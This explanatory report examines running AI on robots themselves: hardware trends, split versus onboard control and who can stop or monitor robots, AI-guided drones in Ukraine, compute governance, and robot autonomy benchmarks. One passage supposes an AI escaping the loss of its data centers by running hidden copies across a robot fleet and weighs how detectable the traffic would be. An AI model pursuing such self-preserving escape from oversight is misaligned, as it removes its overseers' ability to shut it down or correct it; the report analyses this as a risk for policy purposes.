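Hardware is improving steadily but unevenly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the rated calculating speed per watt of the best AI chips doubles about every two years. Robot computers have kept a similar pace. Maheshwari reports that the T5000 is 3.5 times as energy-efficient as the Orin, which came out about three and a half years earlier. That is a gain of roughly 44% a year, some of which comes from calculating with less precise numbers.

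Over the same period, bandwidth grew by only about 9% a year. At that rate, a Jetson would need 13 years to reach the 825 GB per second that Ergo requires for 30 tokens a second. Tesla's plans for AI5 show that a company can increase bandwidth much faster by paying for wider connections to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reported that Tesla expects AI6 to have 80 times the computing power of AI4, but that figure is a poor guide to how fast a robot could produce output.

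More bandwidth also uses more power. Suppose that reading one bit from memory takes 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading the 31 GB of the 62-billion-parameter model then takes about 1.2 joules per token. Nine tokens a second would need 11 watts for memory alone, which a robot could easily supply, but 100 tokens a second would need 124 watts. Power would therefore still limit how fast a robot could run a large model.

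Models have improved faster than chips. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured the capability per parameter of openly available models. For each model, the paper estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to score equally well, and this number was divided by the model's actual parameter count. The best ratio doubled about every three and a half months. If that continued, a model could match today's performance with about a tenth of the parameters after a year. The estimate depends on public benchmarks, and developers often tune small models to them, so general ability has probably improved more slowly.

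*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, measured the accuracy per watt of more than 20 small models on eight kinds of processor, using a million real chat and reasoning queries. Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models accounting for a factor of 3.1 and better processors for 1.7. The share of queries that small models could handle rose from 23.2% to 71.3%. However, all the queries were single exchanges of text, which is an easier test than planning and correcting an hour of physical work.

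Epoch AI has also estimated the delay directly. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) compared the benchmark scores of the strongest models with those of the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card. The open models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be longer, again because small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks.

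Results from December 2026 support that warning. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on a private set of software tasks. Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of the best closed model of the previous generation (55.3) but behind Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3). The gap was much wider on Amazon's very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. On the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, Ergo was only one point behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Opus 5.5. The apparent delay therefore depends heavily on the test. Ergo is also already far too large to run on a robot.

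Models that control robots may have more room to improve at a fixed size than chatbots do, because developers have trained them with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took more than 800 times as many operations as training NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.5, which was released a month earlier.

### When today's strongest models might fit

These trends allow a rough estimate of when a robot could run a model as capable as the strongest ones of December 2026. The following illustration makes four assumptions:

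- The strongest models have 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active. Their developers don't publish the numbers.
- The robot has a computer like the T5000, with 100 GB available for parameters. That is enough for 200 billion at 4 bits.
- Robot computers don't get more memory, because high prices cancel out technical progress.
- Somebody trains a compact model with the best available methods and adapts it for use on robots.

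The model would have to shrink tenfold. The same reduction would cut its active parameters to 10 billion, and the bandwidth rule would then allow about 55 tokens a second.

| Capability per parameter doubles every | Time to shrink tenfold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 12 months | late 2027 |
| 6 months | 20 months | August 2028 |
| 12 months | 40 months | April 2030 |

The first row uses the rate that Xiao and colleagues measured, which is probably too optimistic because models are tuned to benchmarks and can store only a limited number of facts. The other two rates are guesses that allow for both problems. If the strongest models have 5 trillion parameters, the dates move back by 5 to 16 months.

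Epoch AI's estimate of the delay gives a similar answer. The graphics card in that comparison, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, draws up to 575 watts and has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. A T5000 can hold any model that the card can, but runs it at less than a sixth of the speed. Matching the card's speed would require cutting the number of active parameters by a factor of about 6.6, which would take 16 months if capability per parameter doubles every six months. Adding this to the original delay of 6 to 12 months points to a date between October 2028 and April 2029.

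A reasonable estimate is therefore 2028 to 2030 for equal performance on short written tasks, and later for long ones. Remote models will have advanced further by then, so a robot with a network link will still have access to a better model. A robot without a link would still have a model capable of expert-level programming and planning, which affects how people can supervise it. The robot would not necessarily be better at folding towels, because that depends on different training data.

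### Physical ceilings

The energy efficiency of conventional chips can't keep improving indefinitely. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the limit for standard transistor technology in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They added up the minimum energy used in switching transistors, sending signals along the wires between them, and current leaking through switched-off transistors. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the chips available when they wrote.

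The T5000 performs about 8 × 10¹² dense 4-bit operations per joule at full power, nearly 600 times below that ceiling. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, robot computers would reach the ceiling in about 19 years. The ceiling is uncertain, and progress would probably slow as chips approached it, but it leaves much more room for improvement than the estimate for 2028 to 2030 requires.

A more fundamental limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

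minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. The T5000 uses about 44 million times as much energy for each 4-bit operation, but each operation erases many bits, so its energy use per erased bit is closer to the limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

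### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence can fit within a robot's power budget. Estimates of how much computation the brain does are much less certain. Carlsmith (2020) compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

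One method of estimating the brain's computing power counts the signals that pass through its synapses, the connections between neurons, and assigns a number of calculations to each. This gives an estimate of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose function researchers partly understand, such as the retina, estimates how much computing an artificial system needs to do the same job, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. On 20 watts, the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so it can't perform more operations per second than that if each one erases at least one bit.

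Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. The T5000 is rated at 10¹⁵, though its 4-bit operations are less precise than the ones Carlsmith had in mind. At the limit of energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 100-watt processor could do almost 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is above the whole range from the synapse-counting method.

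Robots may therefore have enough raw computing power, but they compare much less favorably with the brain on memory. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. If each stored the equivalent of one 4-bit number, they would hold 50,000 GB, almost 400 times the memory of a T5000. The brain also avoids the bandwidth problem that robots have, because a synapse both stores information and processes the signal that passes through it.

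Neuromorphic chips imitate this arrangement. They place memory beside the circuits that calculate, and many use energy mainly when a signal arrives, as neurons do. They have worked well on small tasks. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues flew a small drone using a neural network that ran on Intel's Loihi chip and turned camera signals into flight commands. The chip drew 0.94 watts when idle, and running the network added only 0.007 to 0.012 watts.

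Results with language models are more modest. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the table above, to Loihi's successor. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as conventional models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy, but they called the results preliminary.

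IBM's NorthPole chip has a brain-like layout but doesn't imitate the brain's signals. IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 of these chips and produced each token in under a millisecond, because the parameters never left the chips. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would fill 16 chips, and the 62-billion-parameter one would need about 140 just to store its parameters.

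## What changes when the AI runs on the machine itself

Where a robot's AI runs largely determines who can stop it, watch it and change it. But most advanced robots use different models for different jobs, because balance and grip need corrections hundreds of times a second, while choosing the next step of a chore needs only a few decisions a second.

### Why developers split control

Delay matters because objects keep moving while a robot waits for instructions. A glass that slips from its hand falls about 0.1 millimeters in 5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), but more than a centimeter in 50. A robot tips over more slowly at first. By a simple pendulum calculation, once a humanoid of roughly human height begins to topple, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. A 50-millisecond delay would make a one-degree lean only slightly worse, but a one-second interruption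 would increase it to about 27 degrees, probably too far to recover.

A remote computer might be able to keep a robot balanced over a link with a short, constant delay, but wireless delays vary and connections drop. Distance also limits remote control. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second would need a data center within 100 kilometers, even if everything else took no time.

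One solution, used in Figure's *Helix*, is to split the work between two models. A 7-billion-parameter model condenses what the robot should do into a list of numbers. A much smaller, faster model uses the latest list, along with new camera images and joint positions, to send movement commands 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each list. Figure trained the smaller model on slightly outdated lists, matched to the delay on the real robot, so that it learned to work despite that delay.

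The large model couldn't do the fast job, even on board. At 4 bits per parameter, running it 200 times a second would require reading 700 GB per second from memory, about two and a half times what a Jetson T5000 can deliver.

Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a successor that adds a third model for balance and whole-body coordination. This model has just 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. *The 2026 Standard Stack* lists other companies' systems that also pair a slower model for understanding with a faster one for movement, including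 NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and AgiBot's GO-2.

All of Helix runs on the robot, but a developer could move the slow model to a data center. In 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), Sri Elaprolu, who leads an AI science and engineering team at Amazon Web Services, says the choice depends on how quickly the robot needs the answer. He would keep motion control and emergency stops on the robot and consider the cloud for anything that can wait for a round trip. His support for local control is more convincing because his employer sells cloud computing. He also says that running one large model for a growing fleet can become expensive, which gives companies a reason to shrink the model.

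### Three arrangements

In the table, "all remote" means a data center computes every movement and the robot carries little more than motor electronics. "Split" means the large model is remote and the fast one is on board. "All onboard" means both models run on the robot, as in Figure's arrangement.

| | All remote | Split | All onboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the link fails | The robot stops or follows a simple fallback | It keeps its balance and may finish a movement, but gets no new plans | It carries on with its task |
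| Who can shut it down | The remote operator, anyone who blocks the link, or a person at the robot | The same people, but a safe stop depends on the onboard model | A person at the robot; the company only while the robot is connected and obeys |
| Who can monitor it | The remote operator, who receives every input and sends every command | The remote operator, who sees the plans but not every movement | Only people nearby, unless the robot sends records |
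| Who can update it | The remote operator, for all robots at once | The remote operator for the planner; the onboard model needs a download | Whoever can install software on each robot |

An operator who runs the AI remotely gets these powers automatically, because the robot can't act without the operator's computers. With onboard AI, the operator has to build them into the robot, and somebody else may be able to remove them. Many companies will want to keep them. According to Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, Figure updates its deployed robots over the air even though Helix runs on board. How independent such a robot is depends on what its owner, its maker or an attacker allows.

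An attacker who takes over the central computers of a remotely controlled fleet takes over every robot they control. Putting the AI on board removes that target, but a shared update system brings back much of the danger. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat update systems and fleet data as a separate layer of the robot, and argue that faults and attacks rarely stay in the layer where they begin. They recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during operation. These could work in all three arrangements because they don't depend on the network or on the AI's cooperation.

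When AI runs onboard, anyone who captures the robot also gets a copy of the model. Ukrainian drone developers encrypt their software for this reason, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### Drones that lose their link

The war in Ukraine is the clearest evidence so far of what happens when an enemy keeps cutting a machine's radio link. Both armies rely on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles, usually to crash an explosive charge into a target. Ukraine made close to three million of them in 2025 and Russia about two million, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Most were originally radio-controlled, and both sides jam the radio signals by transmitting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

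Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian drone team and reported them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, and Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones ended at least another 6%. If the count includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%.

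Onboard guidance addresses the jamming. A pilot chooses the target while the link still works, and if the link fails mid-flight, software on the drone takes over and keeps steering toward the target. One pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometers away without this help (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*).

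Adoption took about three years. The newsletter Trench Art dates the first Ukrainian work to mid-2023. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. By November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder had counted dozens of such systems, some installed in thousands of drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025. Longer-range drones followed in 2026, and that spring began attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

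The equipment is cheap. CSIS reports that a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs around $50 to $100, compared with about $500 for everything used in one of Jajcay's sorties. Operators also need less skill. They can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots lasts about five weeks.

### How far to trust the hit rates

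CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with military organizations and companies, not from a published count of sorties, and some of the companies sell the systems. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024, before this evidence was available, that a Ukrainian official predicted AI would raise hit rates to around 80%.

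The starting point is also doubtful. The same official put most units at 30–50% and only new pilots as low as 10%. CSIS itself says highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. Onboard guidance would improve their results much less than a beginner's.

As a rough estimate from Jajcay's numbers, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62% if onboard guidance had saved every drone that enemy jamming brought down and those drones had then hit as often as the rest. Removing friendly jamming and interference too would have raised it to 68%. Software that also corrects pilots' mistakes could therefore reach 70–80%, but it could not triple or quadruple a competent team's hit rate.

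The economic case holds despite these doubts. In the illustration with a 62% hit rate, adding a $75 module to each drone lowers the cost per hit from about $1,160 to $920. Using the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, the cost would fall from about $3,300 to $770.

Soldiers and developers also report failures. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, fog and snow among the causes of error, and says current systems will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where it is weakest. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) still concluded that AI could not fully replace the operator.

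### The rival answer, and the position in late 2026

A drone can also avoid jamming without onboard AI by trailing a fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal. These drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). But Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that the cable could snag or tangle if the drone turned back.

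The cable keeps a person in control until the end, so its success shows that jamming doesn't force armies to hand control to AI where another kind of link will work. Cables become impractical at longer ranges, which probably helps explain why AI guidance has made such a difference to the drones that attack supply routes. Ukraine quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometers between February and April 2026, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that AI's exact role is very hard to establish.

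By late 2026 the technology was in regular use on both sides. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's autonomous drone and that Russia has AI-enabled drones of its own. In December, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reported that the company was combining with a maker of thermal cameras to expand production. Ukraine's former defense minister has claimed that drones make about 95% of battlefield strikes, as *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported in September. That figure covers all drones, including the many that people steer for the whole flight.

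Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make every decision to strike. Onboard guidance is compatible with this as long as a person picks the target before the link fails. But after that, nobody can call the drone back if the target turns out to be a civilian car. Some newer drones can reportedly identify targets themselves, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

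The evidence applies less directly to ground robots. CSIS describes an attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which Ukraine used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. It found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles. A drone needs to do one thing for a few minutes in open air, which is far easier than moving through a building full of doors and stairs.

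### Rules built around data centers

Large data centers are expensive, few and hard to hide, so governments have used them to oversee advanced AI. Policy researchers call this compute governance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster of closely linked machines in one data center that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

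Such rules cover less of the useful AI as it spreads to many small processors. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²³ operations, one sixteenth of the European threshold. When a million robots each hold a copy, no central service can refuse a dangerous request or record it, and inspectors would have to visit a million machines instead of one building.

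Drones are the extreme case. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer to train small models on small datasets, often starting from open-source vision software. A compute threshold designed for the strongest general models has no effect on models this small.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that running the strongest models and training any large model still require data centers. Elaprolu's division of work fits this reply, because he puts training, simulation and shrinking large models in the cloud and sends only the finished model to the robot. If models running on robots can't match today's strongest models until about 2028 to 2030, regulators also have a few years to examine a capability in data centers before it spreads to robots.

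The reply is persuasive for general-purpose AI but weak for narrow systems. It also covers only what happens before release. A regulator who discovers in 2030 that an onboard model is dangerous can't withdraw it by closing a data center, and an update will change only the robots that install it.

Rules could instead apply to the companies that make robot computers, sell the robots or run the update servers, since there are fewer of these companies than robots. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND have proposed limits on onboard compute. CSIS found that drone software needs frequent retraining as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so developers keep some influence even over drones.

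### A million robots as one computer

A large fleet of robots might have enough combined computing power to replace a data center and house a powerful AI. One million robots, each with a computer like the T5000, would together be rated at about 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second, as much as roughly 115,000 of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips. That is ten times the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, but the fleet still would not have had to be reported under it because the robots aren't in one data center. No such fleet exists yet. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, but many of them just carry containers around warehouses and presumably have much weaker computers.

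Suppose the AI has 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, as in the earlier estimate. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 1,000 GB, so ten robots would each have to hold a tenth of it. To produce a token, each robot would do part of the calculation and pass an intermediate result of about 32 kilobytes to the next. Reading the active parameters would take 0.18 seconds per token. If the robots were in different homes and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, the transfers would add half a second.

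The group would produce about 1.5 tokens a second, so a plan that took 2,000 tokens of reasoning would need 23 minutes. Ten robots in one warehouse, with transfers of 5 milliseconds, could finish it in about eight minutes. A group could work on several requests at once and produce up to about 55 tokens a second in total, but no single answer would arrive sooner. Even at that rate, the robots would use only about 0.1% of their rated computing power, because memory bandwidth limits their speed.

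Most robots would also be busy. A working robot needs its processor for its own task, and extra computing drains its battery. If only docked robots were available, and each spent four hours a day on its dock, a sixth of the fleet could take part at any time.

| One million robots (illustration) | 4-bit operations per second |
|---|---|
| Rated total | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Docked robots only | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
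| Docked robots producing text, one token per memory read | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Processing requests in batches, as data centers do, would raise the last figure, perhaps considerably. But the robots would still depend on the grid. Even standing still, a robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a 100-watt processor and 50 watts of other electronics would last about 13 hours after a power cut.

Training a new model would be much harder than running one. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of the model would occupy 320 robots. After each training step, every robot would have to send 12.5 GB of corrections to its counterparts in the other groups. This would take about 17 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, compared with a quarter of a second over a 400-gigabit data-center link. Uploads alone would take more than three years for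 a run of 100,000 steps. Existing methods that exchange corrections far less often would shorten this, but robots that keep leaving their docks would still disrupt training.

A robot fleet would therefore be a poor place to develop a powerful AI, but it could keep thousands of slow copies running. That could be enough for an AI trying to survive the loss of its data centers. The copies would be hard to hide from whoever runs the network, because each robot in a busy group would send about 14 megabits a second to another robot it normally has no reason to contact. But as models shrink, robots will have less need to pool their computing power. If the estimate of 2028 to 2030 is right, a single robot will by then be able to hold a model that matches today's strongest on short written tasks, without any traffic between robots that could reveal it.

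## What robots can do without human help

In February 2026, robots could work alone in parts of warehouses, on some delivery routes and under water, but they could do very few assembly or household jobs reliably. Rivière and Denain (2026) reached this conclusion in *Where Autonomy Works*, after assessing 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI. They called a robot autonomous only if it perceived its surroundings, made decisions and acted without human control. That excludes most factory robots, which repeat programmed movements, and any robot that a person steers remotely. They rated the best robot for each task, whatever its shape.

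### Five levels of readiness

Rivière and Denain placed each task at one of five levels:

- Early research stage: robots have demonstrated only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
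- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of conditions.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards for safety and quality.

Two of the 14 tasks reached the production level and two reached the pilot level. Three were validated in the lab, five had significant limits and two were at the early research stage. The table lists ten of the 14 tasks.

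| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
| Underwater inspection | Production | Several years of commercial use |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate, a quarter of human speed |
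| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not on the first try |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | Three to five times slower than a person, with no transfer |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots do parts of the job, but none does all of it |
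| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank, and a person drives the screws |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |

Robotic picking works in warehouses because companies can design the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows and retrieves items as different as books and bags of sweets. It works in an area that people don't enter and calls for help when it can't handle something. Roboticists said in interviews that reliability might be as high as 99.9%.

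Whether robots succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time largely determines how many people a fleet needs. For example, if each robot picks 300 items an hour and a worker needs one minute to fix each failure, one worker could look after 20 robots at a 99% success rate and 200 at 99.9%.

Robots that only need to move around do well even in harsh places, because small errors rarely matter. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots are much less reliable at precise work. The US company Physical Intelligence tried a set of challenges called the Robot Olympics, which included unlocking a door with a key, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

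Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. That argument is reasonable for a home where nobody is waiting, but weaker for a factory. A robot working 20 hours a day matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than two and a half times slower. At a quarter of human speed, Figure's package sorter would do five hours' worth of human work in a 20-hour day.

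Reliability is a bigger problem for long jobs, because each step is another chance to fail. Figure's humanoid fully succeeded in 56% of its trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Suppose each trial consisted of 14 independent steps and failed if any step failed. The robot would have succeeded at about 96% of the steps. Raising that to 99% would increase the trial success rate to 87%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore make an unreliable robot useful fairly quickly.

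### Which ratings have changed

Laundry folding is the clearest case for a higher rating. In February, DYNA Robotics was already folding towels for ten commercial clients, and customers accepted 99% of its work, but towels are uniform, unlike household clothes. Memo, a robot made by Sunday, has since folded laundry in 20 unfamiliar homes with almost no remote control. Laundry folding now fits the pilot level because this is a real-world deployment, though limited in scope.

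Figure's home trials strengthen the evidence on tidying but don't clearly justify a higher rating. The trials tested whether the robots' skills transferred to 30 real homes, a far more demanding setting than a laboratory, but they were an experiment, not a service people relied on. Tau Robotics' paid cleaning pilot includes kitchens, and would justify a higher rating for kitchen cleaning if the robots do the whole job without remote help.

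Robots do worse on broader tests. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found robots failing roughly 88% of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's robot failed 44% of its trials, but those trials covered three chores it had trained for. The lower failure rate therefore doesn't show that robots improved over those months.

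Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described a single model that controls the whole robot. Told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. Coordinating legs, torso, arms and hands from one instruction is harder than it looks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

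The model also tied knots and sealed a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Robots had significant limits on another of Epoch's tasks, taking out the trash, partly because none had closed the bag. Tying a knot is a step toward closing it, but a robot must also lift the bag out of the bin without tearing it and carry it outside. Parada gives no success rates and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

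A separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks a job into steps, monitors the robot and checks whether each step has worked. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at identifying when an event happens, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This matters because a robot that doesn't detect that it has dropped a cup will carry on as if it were still holding it. The planner can also stop the robot when someone comes too close.

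Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026, with about 200 tasks and a trial at Mercedes-Benz. In July, Parada had written that the team was still working toward human-level dexterity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* now claims human-level dexterity for hands with 22 independent movements. A factory trial counts as a pilot deployment for the job the robot does there. It doesn't raise the rating for furniture, which requires a robot to build a model it has never seen, or for cooking, which requires it to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

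Amazon's FAR-1, from December 2026, has 62 billion parameters, many more than most robot models, and Amazon is using it with about 500 robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reported that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations. Warehouse picking was already rated at the top level, so FAR-1 can't raise that rating, but it could widen the range of jobs a warehouse robot does.

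FAR-1 probably doesn't run on the robots. A Jetson T5000 has room for a model of this size, but if FAR-1 uses all its parameters for every token, the robot would get only about one movement command a second. A smaller onboard model could turn FAR-1's occasional instructions into faster movements, as in Figure's design. But in a warehouse, Amazon can more easily put a powerful computer in the building and connect the robots to it.

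Even warehouse robots may be dropped soon after launch. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinates several robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon said it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, though it was keeping the underlying technology.

### General models and specialized ones

Robot foundation models have largely replaced models trained from scratch for a single task, at least for difficult manipulation. Every leading company that attempts the hardest tasks in Epoch's assessment uses a foundation model. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a pretrained model adapted to each task matched or beat single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

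Rivière and Denain found that purpose-built commercial robots already work well for warehouse picking, delivery and underwater inspection. A general model has to beat them on cost and reliability in a job that never changes, where its main advantage, versatility, is of little use.

General-purpose chatbots are far from replacing models built to control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models from several companies control of simulated and real robots. In one test, each model used a simulated arm to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. After every movement, it received new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several others completed none.

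Legged robots were even harder for the models to control. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each movement. Keeping a robot upright in real time would take about 83 corrections a second, and the models could make only 0.2 to 0.4. Every model also failed to steer a real four-legged robot around a loop of the office corridors using the robot's camera. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the glass until someone stopped it.

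The models did much better when they could leave the detailed movements to another system. Berman and colleagues paired them with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each arm movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. On familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models interfered with movements that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

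A chatbot that can barely move a robot arm may still be able to use a competent robot controller, and such controllers are widely available for commercial four-legged robots. Berman and colleagues therefore argue that safety tests of a model on its own will understate what it can do as part of a complete robot. Their results may be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark two months later.

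### What the robot dog showed

Project Fetch tested whether an AI model can work out how to use a robot it has not been set up for. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

The task had three phases. The teams first practiced steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that let the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

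The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. According to Ilie and colleagues, Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team gave up on the easiest way to connect because it believed incorrect advice it found online, until the organizers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

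The trial had only two teams. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so working without it may have slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it. During the trial, the Claude team told its robot to move at one meter per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer grabbed the robot before it hit anyone.

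In June 2026, Anthropic repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no technical help.

| Four tasks that both teams finished | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

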